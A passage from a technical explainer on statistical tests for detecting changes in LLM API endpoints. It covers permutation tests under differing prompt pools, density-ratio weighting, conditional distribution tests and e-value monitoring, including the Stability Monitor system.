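The change is no longer hidden, but the unchanged endpoint now produces almost as large a distance as the changed one. With enough data, the test rejects in both cases, as it does whenever the pools differ. If π₁(x)P(y | x) = π₂(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and response y, summing over the responses gives π₁(x) = π₂(x). So if the prompt distributions differ, the hypothesis that the pairs have the same distribution is false, even when P = Q. This is now true even for prompts that the endpoint answers alike.

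Statisticians distinguish the *joint* distribution of prompt and response from the *conditional* distribution of the response given the prompt. Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, warn that a standard two-sample test on joint observations may reject only because the conditioning variables, here the prompts, are distributed differently. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, call such tests "generally inapplicable" to testing whether conditional distributions are equal.

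### What remains exchangeable

Whether a valid shuffle exists depends on how the two sets of prompts are related. The table assumes that the endpoint has not changed and that the tester collected the responses independently.

| Relation between the prompts | What is exchangeable |
|---|---|
| Same list, different numbers of responses per prompt | Responses to the same prompt |
| Two random draws from one source | Whole prompts, each with all its responses |
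| Overlapping lists | Responses to the same shared prompt |
| Different mixes of the same prompts | Responses to the same prompt, if it occurs in both samples |
| Disjoint pools | Nothing |

The mildest problem is when the two samples have different numbers of responses to the same prompt. Suppose the list has one prompt of each type, and the tester collects 50 responses to each prompt for the reference sample, but 75 to one and 25 to the other for the new sample. The pooled "yes" rates are again 50% and 70%. Within-prompt shuffling avoids the false alarm because every relabelling keeps each sample's original number of responses per prompt. This works as long as those numbers do not depend on the responses.

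Two samples can share no prompts and still support a valid test if they are drawn at random from the same source. Suppose a tester writes 50 prompts and randomly assigns 25 to each sample. Every split into two sets of 25 was equally likely, so the tester can exchange whole prompts between the samples, provided that each prompt has the same number of responses. If the tester instead puts the 25 oldest prompts in the reference sample, the prompts are no longer exchangeable.

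When two prompt lists overlap, only responses to the shared prompts can be compared. If a company replaces ten of its 25 prompts, for example, the result covers only the other 15, which can greatly affect the test's power. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, the test detected a model running at 8-bit precision 11% of the time with English passages and 100% of the time with French ones. A company that dropped its French prompts could lose most of its chance of detecting such a change.

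The ten added prompts may also matter most. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) compares conditional distributions and averages the differences over the contexts that occur in deployment, to find changes relevant to current use. By that standard, the test should include the added prompts and exclude the retired ones, but the company has no reference responses to the added prompts.

If the pools contain the same prompts in different proportions, some prompts may occur in both samples by chance, and the tester can compare the responses to those. Exact repeats are rare in free-form conversations, so the tester might instead group the questions by topic and shuffle within each topic. This works for types A and B because every question of the same type has the same "yes" rate, but questions within a real topic vary more. For example, a shop's customers might mostly ask about delivery dates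 in December and missing parcels in January, so the "delivery" questions in the two samples would still come from different mixes.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that if the conditioning variable is continuous, so that no value occurs twice, a test with a false positive rate of at most 5% for all such pairs of distributions has at most 5% power against any change. Such a test does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

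The reason is that an unchanged endpoint could produce almost any pattern of responses if its behavior depended on sufficiently fine details of the prompt. With only one response to each prompt, the tester can't distinguish that from a change. The theorem doesn't apply directly to prompts, which are text rather than continuous numbers, but a large collection of prompts that never repeat is similar. The two Fisher questions show that small details can matter. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tester has to add assumptions, for example that similar prompts have similar output distributions.

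Disjoint pools make the problem worse because no prompt has both old and new responses, so P and Q can't be compared directly. A difference between the samples could come entirely from the prompts, and the samples could match even if the model had changed. Lee and colleagues, like Yan and Zhang, rule this case out by assuming that both pools cover the same range of prompts.

Bordino and Berrett write that testing becomes easier when the two distributions cover different ranges. This is true for their hypothesis, that the two densities differ by a given positive ratio, because a prompt that is possible in only one pool immediately contradicts it. But that contradiction only shows that the prompts differ, which an endpoint tester already knows.

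### Several responses to each prompt

A tester who draws both sets of prompts at random from one source can still get many false alarms if they shuffle the responses individually. Suppose types A and B are equally likely and the tester draws 25 fresh prompts for each sample, with ten responses per prompt. Every response in both samples has a 50% chance of being "yes", but the responses are not exchangeable, because two responses to the same prompt agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for responses to two separately drawn prompts.

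The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures this dependence as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. A yes-or-no answer with an overall rate of 50% has a variance of 0.25. Each prompt's own "yes" rate is 0.4 above or below the average, which gives a variance between prompts of 0.4² = 0.16. The correlation is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{0.16}{0.25} = 0.64.$$

With m prompts, n responses to each and a variance of σ² per response, the variance of the sample's "yes" rate is

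$$\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. With ten responses per prompt, it is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76, so the standard deviation of the "yes" rate is √6.76 = 2.6 times what it would be if all the responses were independent. Shuffling individual responses does not reproduce this extra variation, because it scatters each prompt's ten responses across both groups.

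In about 20% of comparisons, one sample contains at least five more type A prompts than the other by chance. If the reference sample has ten type A prompts and the new one has 15, the expected "yes" rates are 42% and 58%. The true standard deviation of the difference in "yes" rates is 0.116, but among the shuffled groups it is only about 0.045. A difference of 0.16 therefore looks like 3.6 standard deviations instead of 1.4.

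Collecting more responses per prompt increases the false positive rate:

| Responses per prompt | Design effect | Approximate false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 13% |
| 5 | 3.56 | 30% |
| 10 | 6.76 | 45% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 73% |

Using more prompts would not help, because the design effect does not depend on the number of prompts. The problem disappears with one response per prompt, because shuffling single responses is then the same as shuffling whole prompts.

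A correlation of 0.64 is not extreme. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions on behalf of 340 respondents, ten times each. The correlation among repeated answers ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash on both. At 0.98, the design effect for ten responses is 9.8, so the ten together provide only slightly more information than a single response.

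*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar range for models that judged the same items repeatedly. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation ρ between repeated ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Further repetition adds little because the equivalent number of independent ratings can never exceed 1/ρ. For the model with the lowest correlation, going from 10 ratings to 20 raised that number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

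These figures concern the average over a population of items or prompts, so they don't contradict the earlier advice to collect several responses per prompt. When both samples use the same fixed list of prompts, the differences between prompts cancel out of the comparison, and repeated responses are valuable.

Related prompts can cause the same problem as repeated responses. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest and used six paraphrases of each, for 180 prompts. Because a model's answers to paraphrases of one question tend to be similar, Kaplan treated the question as the independent unit and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. The correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Kaplan also notes that a study using Betley and colleagues' well-known eight-question test for misalignment has only eight independent questions,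 however many replies it collects.

Kaplan put the same questions to every model, so within-prompt shuffling would have been valid for testing whether the answers to those questions had changed. The clustering matters for estimating the average change over questions of that kind. It would also matter for shuffling if a tester drew different questions for the two samples, because each question would have to move with all its paraphrases and their responses, leaving 30 units per sample instead of 180. If a tester samples whole conversations from a log, each conversation's messages must also stay together.

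### Why a null run can miss the problem

A null run that uses one prompt list for both samples can't detect a difference between pools, because it makes π₁ and π₂ equal. In the example with types A and B, suppose the tester runs the pooled test on two samples from the unchanged endpoint, both collected with the reference pool. Both "yes" rates are 50%, and the test rejects about 5% of the time, as it should. The real comparison, with the new pool and 100 responses in each sample, rejects 79% of the time.

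Published null runs also use the same prompts for both samples, so they support the tests only for shared prompts and provide no evidence about comparisons across pools. When Gao and colleagues compared eight full-precision models with themselves, their test rejected 4 to 7% of the time. They repeated the experiment with ten sets of 25 prompts, but both samples in each comparison used the same set. In Kaplan's null test, the same model likewise answers the same questions twice.

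Randomly splitting a stored collection of responses similarly fails to reveal the correlation among responses to one prompt. If each prompt has ten responses and the tester divides all the responses at random, most prompts end up in both halves, and the test rejects at the nominal rate. A null run reveals the correlation only if the tester draws new prompts for each sample, as in the real comparison. With ten responses per prompt, about 45% of those runs would reject.

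To expose a difference between pools, the tester has to send both the reference and the new prompts to the same endpoint at about the same time, so that any systematic difference in the responses comes from the prompts. But if the tester can still send the reference prompts to the current endpoint, it is better to compare the responses with the stored ones, prompt by prompt.

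## Valid comparisons when the prompt pools differ

When the prompts have changed between versions, the tester has the old version's responses to the old prompts and the new version's responses to the new prompts. Running the new version on the old prompts, or the old version on the new prompts, would give a comparison on matched prompts, for which within-prompt shuffling is valid however much the pools differ. The tester should try this first, because every other method replaces the missing responses with an assumption or gives up part of the comparison.

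### Collecting the missing responses

The tester can send the old prompts to the current endpoint using only the stored texts and settings. Collecting ten responses to each of 25 prompts takes 250 requests. The result covers only the old prompts, which may no longer reflect how people use the endpoint.

If the tester can still run the old version, from a dated snapshot or published weights, they can compare both versions on the new prompts, which reflect current use. They can also interleave requests to the two versions, which is impossible with stored responses.

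A snapshot may no longer behave as the old endpoint did, because the provider may have changed the software or hardware behind it. To check, the tester can also send the snapshot some of the old prompts and compare its responses with the stored ones. If the test detects a difference, the snapshot is not a reliable substitute. When a provider announces that it will retire a version, the tester should collect responses to any prompts that might matter later.

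Sometimes neither option is available. An auditor may have to compare two past periods from logs after the provider has withdrawn both model versions. Old prompts may refer to files that no longer exist, or privacy rules may forbid resending customers' messages.

### Comparing only the shared prompts

If some prompts occur in both samples, the tester can restrict the comparison to those prompts. Only prompts with identical wording count as shared. A prompt may have different numbers of old and new responses, as long as the tester does not choose the numbers by looking at the responses.

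Unequal numbers of responses require two adjustments to the statistic. With n_x old and n_y new responses, the chance variation in a prompt's energy distance is roughly proportional to 1/n_x + 1/n_y, so it is three times as large with ten old and two new responses as with ten of each. Multiplying each prompt's energy distance by n_x n_y/(n_x + n_y) corrects for this. If any prompt has only one new response, the unbiased formula divides by zero, so the tester should use the version with self-pairs for all prompts.

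Leaving out prompts reduces power. If a company has replaced ten of its 25 prompts and a change affects all prompts equally, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by 23%. The company may be unable to collect more old responses, but it can make up the loss by collecting about 18 new responses per shared prompt instead of ten. Further new responses help less and less, and with ten old responses per prompt, even an unlimited number of new ones would only double the ratio.

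### Shuffling whole prompts

If both sets of prompts are random draws from the same source, the tester can exchange whole prompts between the samples, each with all its responses. The cost is that differences between prompts no longer cancel out. Take the endpoint that answers "yes" 90% of the time to type A questions and 10% of the time to type B, and suppose an update lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. The tester compares overall "yes" rates, using 25 prompts per sample and ten responses per prompt:

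- If both samples use the same 25 prompts, within-prompt shuffling detects the change about 97% of the time.
- If each sample has its own 25 random prompts, half of each type on average, whole-prompt shuffling detects it about 14% of the time. Reaching 97% would take roughly 500 prompts per sample.

With fresh prompts, it is therefore better to use many prompts and few responses to each. If the tester sends 250 different prompts once each, keeping the number of requests the same, the test detects the change about 62% of the time.

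A shared source is easy to guarantee when the tester draws both sets at random from a fixed bank of prompts, but not when the prompts come from customer traffic in different months. The tester can check the traffic by running an energy-distance test on embeddings of the prompts themselves. A rejection shows that the pools differ and rules out this method. With only 25 prompts per sample, however, a failure to reject is weak evidence that the pools match.

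### Weighted shuffling with a known density ratio

Some testers know exactly how their pools differ. Suppose an auditor drew the reference prompts uniformly from a bank, then drew the new ones with three times the weight on medical questions. The density ratio r(x) = π₂(x)/π₁(x) is then three times as high for medical questions as for the others. Bordino and Berrett's *density ratio permutation test* uses this ratio to make some relabellings more likely than others.

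Let S be the set of prompt-response pairs that a relabelling assigns to the new sample. The test chooses S with probability

$$\Pr(S) = \frac{\prod_{i\in S} r(x_i)}{\sum_{S'} \prod_{i\in S'} r(x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all sets of the same size. Multiplying r by a constant changes nothing, so the tester needs to know only the relative values.

To see why this works, suppose the endpoint has not changed, so that P = Q. The joint probability of the observed pairs, with the pairs in S in the new sample, is

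$$\prod_{i\notin S}\pi_1(x_i)P(y_i\mid x_i)\prod_{i\in S}\pi_2(x_i)P(y_i\mid x_i) = \Big[\prod_{\text{all } i}\pi_1(x_i)P(y_i\mid x_i)\Big]\prod_{i\in S} r(x_i).$$

The part in square brackets does not depend on the labels, so given the pairs without their labels, the real labelling follows exactly the distribution from which the test draws its relabellings. This makes the real and relabelled datasets exchangeable, and the usual p-value formula is then valid for any statistic and any sample size.

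In the example from the previous section, r is 1.5 for type A and 0.5 for type B. With two pairs of each type and a new sample of two, there are six possible new samples:

| New sample | Number of ways | Weight of each | Weighted probability | Uniform probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two A | 1 | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 0.409 | 0.167 |
| One A, one B | 4 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.545 | 0.667 |
| Two B | 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.167 |

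Weighted shuffling puts two type A pairs in the new sample nine times as often as two type B pairs. With 100 responses in each sample, the relabelled samples contain about 50 and 75 type A questions, like the real samples. Their "yes" rates are around 50% and 70%, so the energy distance of 0.08 that caused false alarms is now typical of relabelled samples.

For a few categories, Bordino and Berrett draw the number of pairs from each category directly, using a known distribution (Fisher's noncentral hypergeometric). For other data, they start from the real labels and match reference pairs with new pairs at random. They swap the labels of two matched pairs with probability

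$$\frac{r(x_{\text{ref}})}{r(x_{\text{ref}})+r(x_{\text{new}})}.$$

A type A pair in the reference sample and a type B pair in the new sample swap 75% of the time, while the reverse arrangement swaps 25% of the time. After many rounds, this produces one relabelling, the common starting point. The program then runs a separate series of swaps from there to produce each relabelling used in the test. The real labelling is the same number of rounds from the starting point as all the others, which keeps them exchangeable. The test is valid for any number of rounds, but with too few, the relabellings stay close to the real labels and the test loses power. Bordino and Berrett used 50 rounds and 99 relabellings.

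The ordinary energy distance is valid here but can be a poor test statistic. In the earlier example, an update cancelled the effect of the new prompt mix, so both samples had a "yes" rate of 50%. The observed distance is about 0, while the relabelled distances are typically around 0.04. A test that rejects only for large distances would miss the change.

Bordino and Berrett solve this with a weighted version of MMD, and the same weights work in the energy distance. When the samples are equal in size and r is scaled to average 1 over the reference pool, each reference response gets weight r/(1 + r) and each new response gets 1/(1 + r). The reference and new weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for type A, and 0.33 and 0.67 for type B. Both weighted samples are then 64% type A. If the endpoint has not changed, both have a "yes" rate of 61%. After the update, the reference rate is still 61% but the new rate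 is 46%, so the change is visible again.

If a prompt has several responses, they have to move together, and the prompt's ratio counts only once in the product.

A simpler alternative is to resample the reference responses so that their prompts match the new mix, then shuffle as usual. For example, keeping every type A response and a random third of the type B responses discards a third of the reference sample, and more extreme ratios discard more. In one of Bordino and Berrett's simulations, where r(x) is proportional to exp(−4x²), resampling kept only about 83 of 250 reference observations on average. Their test used all 250 and had clearly higher power.

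### When the tester has to estimate the ratio

If the ratio is unknown, the tester can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If the training set has equal numbers of both, a prompt to which the classifier assigns a 60% probability of being new has an estimated ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Training doesn't require responses, so the tester can use any prompts from the two pools, including ones that the endpoint never received. The training data should be separate from the pairs used in the test.

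The test is then no longer exact. Bordino and Berrett prove that its false positive rate is at most

$$\alpha + \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat\pi_2^{\,m},\, \pi_2^{\,m}\big).$$

Here α is the significance level, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The two distributions are those of m prompts drawn from the true new pool and m prompts drawn from the pool implied by the estimated ratio. Even a small error in the ratio becomes easier to detect as m grows, so a larger test needs a more accurate ratio.

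Suppose the tester believes that 70% of the new pool is type A, but the true share is 75%. With 100 responses in each sample, the bound is about 47%, which is the worst case over all possible statistics. For the pooled "yes" rate, the false positive rate would be around 16%, still three times the intended level.

In Bordino and Berrett's simulations, the false positive rate depended heavily on how the ratio was estimated. The true ratio was r(x) = 2x, and each sample had 250 observations. Linear logistic regression gave a false positive rate of 52% with an estimation sample of 100 and 14% with one of 2,000. This method assumes that the logarithm of the ratio is linear in x, which is false here, so more data cannot fully correct the estimate. A more flexible method, which fits the ratio directly instead of training a classifier, gave rates of 9.5% and 6.5% with the same two estimation sample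 sizes.

### Why free-text prompts need an assumption

Estimating the ratio is one way to compare conditional distributions. The theorem by Lee and colleagues from the previous section applies to every test that compares them. With continuous variables, a test that keeps its false positive rate at 5% for every possible unchanged endpoint detects any given change at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even if all the values lie in a bounded range.

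Suppose an update lowers an endpoint's "yes" rate from 70% to 50%. Suppose a second endpoint never changes, but answers "yes" 70% of the time to questions with one spelling of a name and 50% of the time to questions with another. If almost all the old prompts use the first spelling and almost all the new ones use the second, the two endpoints produce practically the same data. A test that rarely rejects for the unchanged endpoint must therefore also rarely reject for the changed one. With continuous variables, the detail that determines the rate can be so many decimal places out that no sample would reveal it.

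If the same prompts recur in both samples, the tester can compare the responses to each prompt and tell the two endpoints apart. If prompts never repeat, the tester has to assume that the spelling doesn't matter or know how much more often the spelling occurs in the new pool. The theorem doesn't rule out the density ratio permutation test, because that test assumes the ratio is known. If the endpoint hasn't changed but the tester's ratio ignores the spelling, the ratio is wrong and the test can give a false alarm.

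The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar prompts have similar response distributions. Yan and Zhang, for example, assume that the joint density of prompts and responses is twice differentiable with respect to the prompt, with bounded second derivatives. This prevents the response distribution from changing abruptly between neighboring prompts, so the tester can use responses to one prompt to learn about nearby prompts.

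That is a strong assumption for language models, as the two nearly identical questions about R. A. Fisher showed. An embedding may also map two different wordings to almost the same point, or to exactly the same point. Suppose the old and new prompts have the same embeddings but different wordings, and the wording affects the response. The response distributions given the *embedding* then differ even if the endpoint has not changed, and more data makes the test more likely to reject.

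### Tests of the conditional distribution

Such an assumption makes several tests possible. The conceptually simplest ones reweight the responses, as in Lee and colleagues' density-ratio framework. For types A and B, multiplying each reference response's weight by r raises the reference "yes" rate from 50% to 70%. An unchanged endpoint would also have a new rate of 70%, so the comparison now reveals the update that had left the new rate at 50%. Lee and colleagues apply this reweighting to MMD and to a classifier for distinguishing old prompt-response pairs from new ones. If the endpoint has not changed, the classifier's weighted accuracy should be about 50%.

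Their other framework uses tests of *conditional independence*. If the endpoint has not changed, the label "old" or "new" provides no information about a response once the prompt is known. One such test, the generalized covariance measure, predicts both the response and the label from the prompt and multiplies the two prediction errors. The products average zero if the endpoint has not changed.

Most conditional independence tests assume that the labels are random, but in endpoint testing the tester fixes the sample sizes in advance. Ignoring this difference can invalidate some tests. Lee and colleagues therefore choose a total slightly below the full number of pairs, draw the number of old pairs from a binomial distribution, and discard the pairs they don't need. If either sample has too few pairs, they do not reject the null hypothesis. With 500 pairs in each sample and the settings from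 their experiments, the procedure uses 926 of the 1,000 pairs.

The *conditional energy distance* of Yan and Zhang is the closest relative of the test for matched prompts. At a prompt x, it is

$$2E\big(\|Y-Y'\| \mid x\big) - E\big(\|Y-\tilde Y\| \mid x\big) - E\big(\|Y'-\tilde Y'\| \mid x\big),$$

where Y and Ỹ are old responses to x, and Y′ and Ỹ′ are new ones. Since the data may contain no responses to exactly that prompt, Yan and Zhang use responses to nearby prompts, with more weight on closer ones. They then combine the distances over all prompts, giving the most weight to regions where both pools have many prompts.

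The p-value comes from a *local bootstrap*, which replaces each response with one drawn at random from the old and new responses to similar prompts, then recomputes the statistic. This simulates an unchanged endpoint while keeping the prompts fixed.

In Yan and Zhang's simulations, with one covariate (a number in place of the prompt), false positive rates were 3.6 to 6.0% at the 5% level. With 100 observations per sample, the test detected changes in the slope or level of the response about 95% of the time, but it detected a doubling of the noise variance only 28% of the time. The number of operations the test needs grows with the fourth power of the sample size, compared with the square for the ordinary energy distance. The smoothing also introduces a bias that is never negligible with four or more covariates, and prompt embeddings have far more than four.

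Lee and colleagues compared these approaches, including a later version of the conditional energy distance, using ten covariates and a shift in the average response. In the easier setting, the density ratio was bounded. In the harder one, some covariate values could be arbitrarily more likely in one pool than in the other. These are the rejection rates at the 5% level with a sample size of 2,000:

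| Test | False positives, bounded ratio | Power, bounded ratio | False positives, unbounded ratio | Power, unbounded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted MMD | 6.2% | 100% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Weighted classifier | 6.4% | 99.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Generalized covariance measure | 6.0% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 70.2% |
| Conditional energy distance | 6.0% | 98.8% | 5.8% | 52.0% |

The weighted tests lose almost all their power when the ratio is unbounded, because a few observations receive most of the weight. In this simulation, the pools' averages differed by one standard deviation in four of the ten covariates. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the number of observations by the average squared weight, which here is e⁴, or about 55, so 2,000 weighted observations have an effective sample size of about 37. Weighting can fail even when the pools look alike in every coordinate,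 since a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations in each of 400 independent embedding coordinates would reduce the effective sample size just as much.

No test was best in every simulation. The generalized covariance measure did well here because the average response had changed, but it lost power when the main change was in the spread. Small samples also caused false alarms. With a sample size of 200 in the bounded setting, the weighted classifier rejected the null hypothesis 22% of the time when the distributions had not changed.

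The method for estimating the ratio also affected the false positive rate. On a superconductor dataset with 81 covariates, several weighted tests rejected too often when Lee and colleagues used linear logistic regression. A more flexible version largely solved the problem.

*A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) uses ranks instead of distances. It gives every prompt-response pair a score, such as an estimate of how much more likely the response was under the old version. It then counts how often an old pair scores below a new one, weighting the old pairs by the density ratio. If the endpoint is unchanged, the weighted share averages one half, whatever the score. A poor score therefore reduces power without causing false alarms, but errors in the weights can cause them. *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution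 Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) adds a correction that makes the result less sensitive to these errors.

Bordino and Berrett compared these rank tests with their own permutation test on data about diamonds, estimating the ratio by linear logistic regression. With a sample size of 2,000, their test had a false positive rate of 3.5% and a power of 72%. Hu and Lei's test had 9.3% and 93%, and Chen and Lei's had 4.0% and 80%. However, Bordino and Berrett drew the prices independently of the diamonds' features, so the mix of features could not affect the prices. The experiment therefore left out the main danger in endpoint testing, where responses depend strongly on the prompts.

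A more recent test, by Zhu and Zhao, uses *flow matching*, a technique for training generative models. They draw a noise vector Z and a random number t between 0 and 1, and mix the noise with a response Y to get (1 − t)Z + tY. They then train a neural network to predict Y − Z from the mixture, t and the prompt. Under regularity conditions, two versions of an endpoint have the same output distributions exactly when the best possible predictions are the same for both.

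Zhu and Zhao train one such network on both samples together, and another to predict whether a pair is old or new. They then multiply the two prediction errors, as in the generalized covariance measure. If the endpoint has not changed, the product averages zero for every input. The test statistic approximately follows a normal distribution, so the test needs no shuffling. The approximation requires the product of the two networks' estimation errors to shrink faster than 1/√n, so a very accurate model of the label can make up for a less accurate model of the responses.

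With 2,000 observations per sample, the flow-matching test had a false positive rate of 5.2 to 6.4% in all of Zhu and Zhao's simulations. When a single response variable shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, its power was 65% with five covariates and 62% with 100, compared with 45% and 32% for their version of Hu and Lei's test. When the noise doubled instead, the flow-matching test detected the change every time with five covariates and 58% of the time with 100. With 100 covariates and three response variables, a competing test based on a diffusion model had 100% power, compared with 57% for the flow-matching test.

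In the simulations with 100 covariates where the change to detect was in the noise, Hu and Lei's test rejected 47% of the time even when the noise had not changed. The pools differed by 0.4 standard deviations in every covariate, so the average squared weight was e¹⁶, or about nine million, which probably caused the false alarms.

These results don't transfer directly to endpoint testing. The responses in Zhu and Zhao's simulations had at most three coordinates, while response embeddings have hundreds, so it is safer to reduce each response to a few numbers or categories first. The tests also assume independent observations, and responses to the same prompt are not independent.

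An auditor comparing two past periods can check the chosen method with null runs, sending both sets of prompts to one endpoint that is still available and applying the full procedure to the responses. If much more than 5% of repeated runs result in rejection, the method doesn't adequately correct for the difference between these pools. A rate near 5% is some evidence that it does, but the withdrawn versions may have responded differently to the prompts' wording.

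### Pools with no overlap

If no prompt could have come from both pools, the data contain no direct evidence about whether the endpoint has changed. Hu and Lei exclude prompts that could have come from only one pool from their hypothesis, because one could define the old version's output distribution for the new prompts arbitrarily.

The density ratio permutation test would never reject in this case. The ratio is zero for every old prompt and infinite for every new one, so only the real labelling has positive probability. Every relabelling the test draws therefore matches the real one, and the p-value is always 1.

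Software that estimates the ratio can hide poor overlap between the pools. Logistic regression, for example, normally produces finite ratios even for disjoint pools, so the program still reports a p-value. Testers can check for this by measuring how well a classifier distinguishes the pools on held-out prompts. If it is almost always right, the pools barely overlap and the p-value depends mainly on the model used to estimate the ratio.

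To go further, the tester must assume how the endpoint's behavior on one pool relates to its behavior on the other. If the old prompts were arithmetic questions in English and the new ones ask for letters in Portuguese, no such assumption is credible. The tester can still collect a reference sample on the new prompts and use it to detect later changes, but not past ones.

| Situation | Remedy | Main cost or assumption |
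|---|---|---|
| The current endpoint can receive the old prompts, or the old version can receive the new ones | Collect the missing responses and shuffle within prompts | Extra requests |
| The prompt lists overlap | Compare the shared prompts only | No result for the other prompts |
| Both sets of prompts are random draws from one source | Shuffle whole prompts with all their responses | Many more prompts for the same power |
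| The pools overlap and the density ratio is known | Density ratio permutation test | The ratio must be correct |
| The pools overlap but the ratio is unknown | Density ratio permutation test with an estimated ratio, or another conditional test | Smoothness or an accurate ratio, and large samples |
| The pools do not overlap | No valid test of past changes; start a new reference sample | Only later changes are detectable |

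## Repeating the test over time

Monitoring an endpoint means repeating the test, and a threshold that suits a single test gives many false alarms over a long series. Eight tests a day make 240 in 30 days. At the 5% level, an unchanged endpoint should produce about 240 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms in a month is about five in a million.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the tester rejects only when p is at most 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, the chance of even one false alarm in the 30 days is at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other. Getting a p-value that low takes at least 4,799 relabellings. The tester also has to fix the number of tests in advance, and the correction does not combine weak evidence across tests, so an endpoint that gave a p-value of 0.01 at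 every test for a month would never trigger an alarm.

Adding each day's responses to one growing sample and checking its p-value doesn't help. With most ordinary tests, someone who keeps adding data and stops as soon as p falls to 0.05 will eventually reject a true null hypothesis (Ramdas and Wang, 2024, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*). Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

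### E-values

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence that the hypothesis is false. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%, because if such values were more frequent, they alone would push the average above 1.

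A tester can convert a p-value into an e-value with any decreasing function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One such function is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

| p-value | e-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 |
| 0.000625 | 20 |

The simpler formula 1/p does not work because its average is infinite. The conversion weakens the evidence from a single test, since a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, far below 20. But it produces e-values, which are easy to combine.

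A p-value of zero would become an infinite e-value and trigger an alarm at once, and no later result could offset it. The corrected formula never gives zero, so it limits the e-value to √(N + 1)/2, which is 15.8 with 999 relabellings and 50 with 9,999.

The most powerful way to combine e-values is to multiply them, like a gambler who stakes all the winnings on the next bet. This requires each e-value to average at most 1 *given all the earlier results*. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then guarantees that

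$$\Pr(E_1E_2\cdots E_t \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

The chance that the product ever reaches 20 on an unchanged endpoint is at most 5%, even if monitoring never ends. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough for an alarm, since each contributes a factor of 5 and 5 × 5 = 25. The tester can look at every result and stop at any time. *E-values* (2019) points out that 1 divided by the highest product so far is also a valid p-value for the whole series.

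Sequential testing can reduce the amount of data needed. Ramdas and Wang give the example of deciding whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, with error rates of 5% in both directions. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses, while a sequential test that multiplies likelihood ratios needs about 139 on average.

Multiplying e-values delays detection when a change follows a long quiet period. With the conversion above, the product for an unchanged endpoint typically shrinks by about 18% per test, so after 100 tests it is around four billionths. If the endpoint then changes and every p-value is 0.001, the product takes nine more tests to reach 20. Ramdas and Wang describe a remedy in which the tester bets only a fraction λ of the current product, multiplying it by (1 − λ) + λE instead of E. The tester chooses λ from the earlier e-values and sets it to 0 while their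 average is at most 1. The product then shrinks little in quiet periods, but after a change the tester needs some time to increase λ.

### Stability Monitor

Stability Monitor, which Leshin and colleagues described in March 2026, combines the energy-distance test with e-values. The system embeds each set of 800 short responses to form a *fingerprint*. The first fingerprint is the baseline, and the system compares each later one with it using the summed energy distance and within-prompt shuffling. After each comparison, it uses e-values to combine all the p-values since the baseline. If the combined evidence passes a fixed threshold, the system records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the new baseline.

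To validate the system, Leshin and colleagues hosted models themselves and took a fingerprint every hour. After a few fingerprints, they changed one thing:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Numerical precision | Qwen2.5-14B from 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
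| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Each change produced exactly one alarm, and the system found the endpoint stable before the change and after the reset. The system detected 8-bit precision at the first attempt, which matters most because providers can make that change quietly to save money. It might have missed the temperature change if it had judged each fingerprint separately instead of accumulating evidence.

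Leshin and colleagues compared live endpoints from several providers of the same Kimi model over two days in November 2025. Fingerprints from the same provider were closer to each other than to any other provider's, so a fingerprint could identify which of the known providers was serving the model. They also measured each provider's distance from all the others combined and divided it by the median of these distances. This ratio identifies an unusual provider, but it would not detect a change that affected all providers equally.

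Every alarm replaces the baseline, so DeepInfra's near-constant alarms that month mean that its fingerprints kept differing from very recent ones. Of the live alarms that Leshin and colleagues describe, a provider has confirmed only the one at Parasail.

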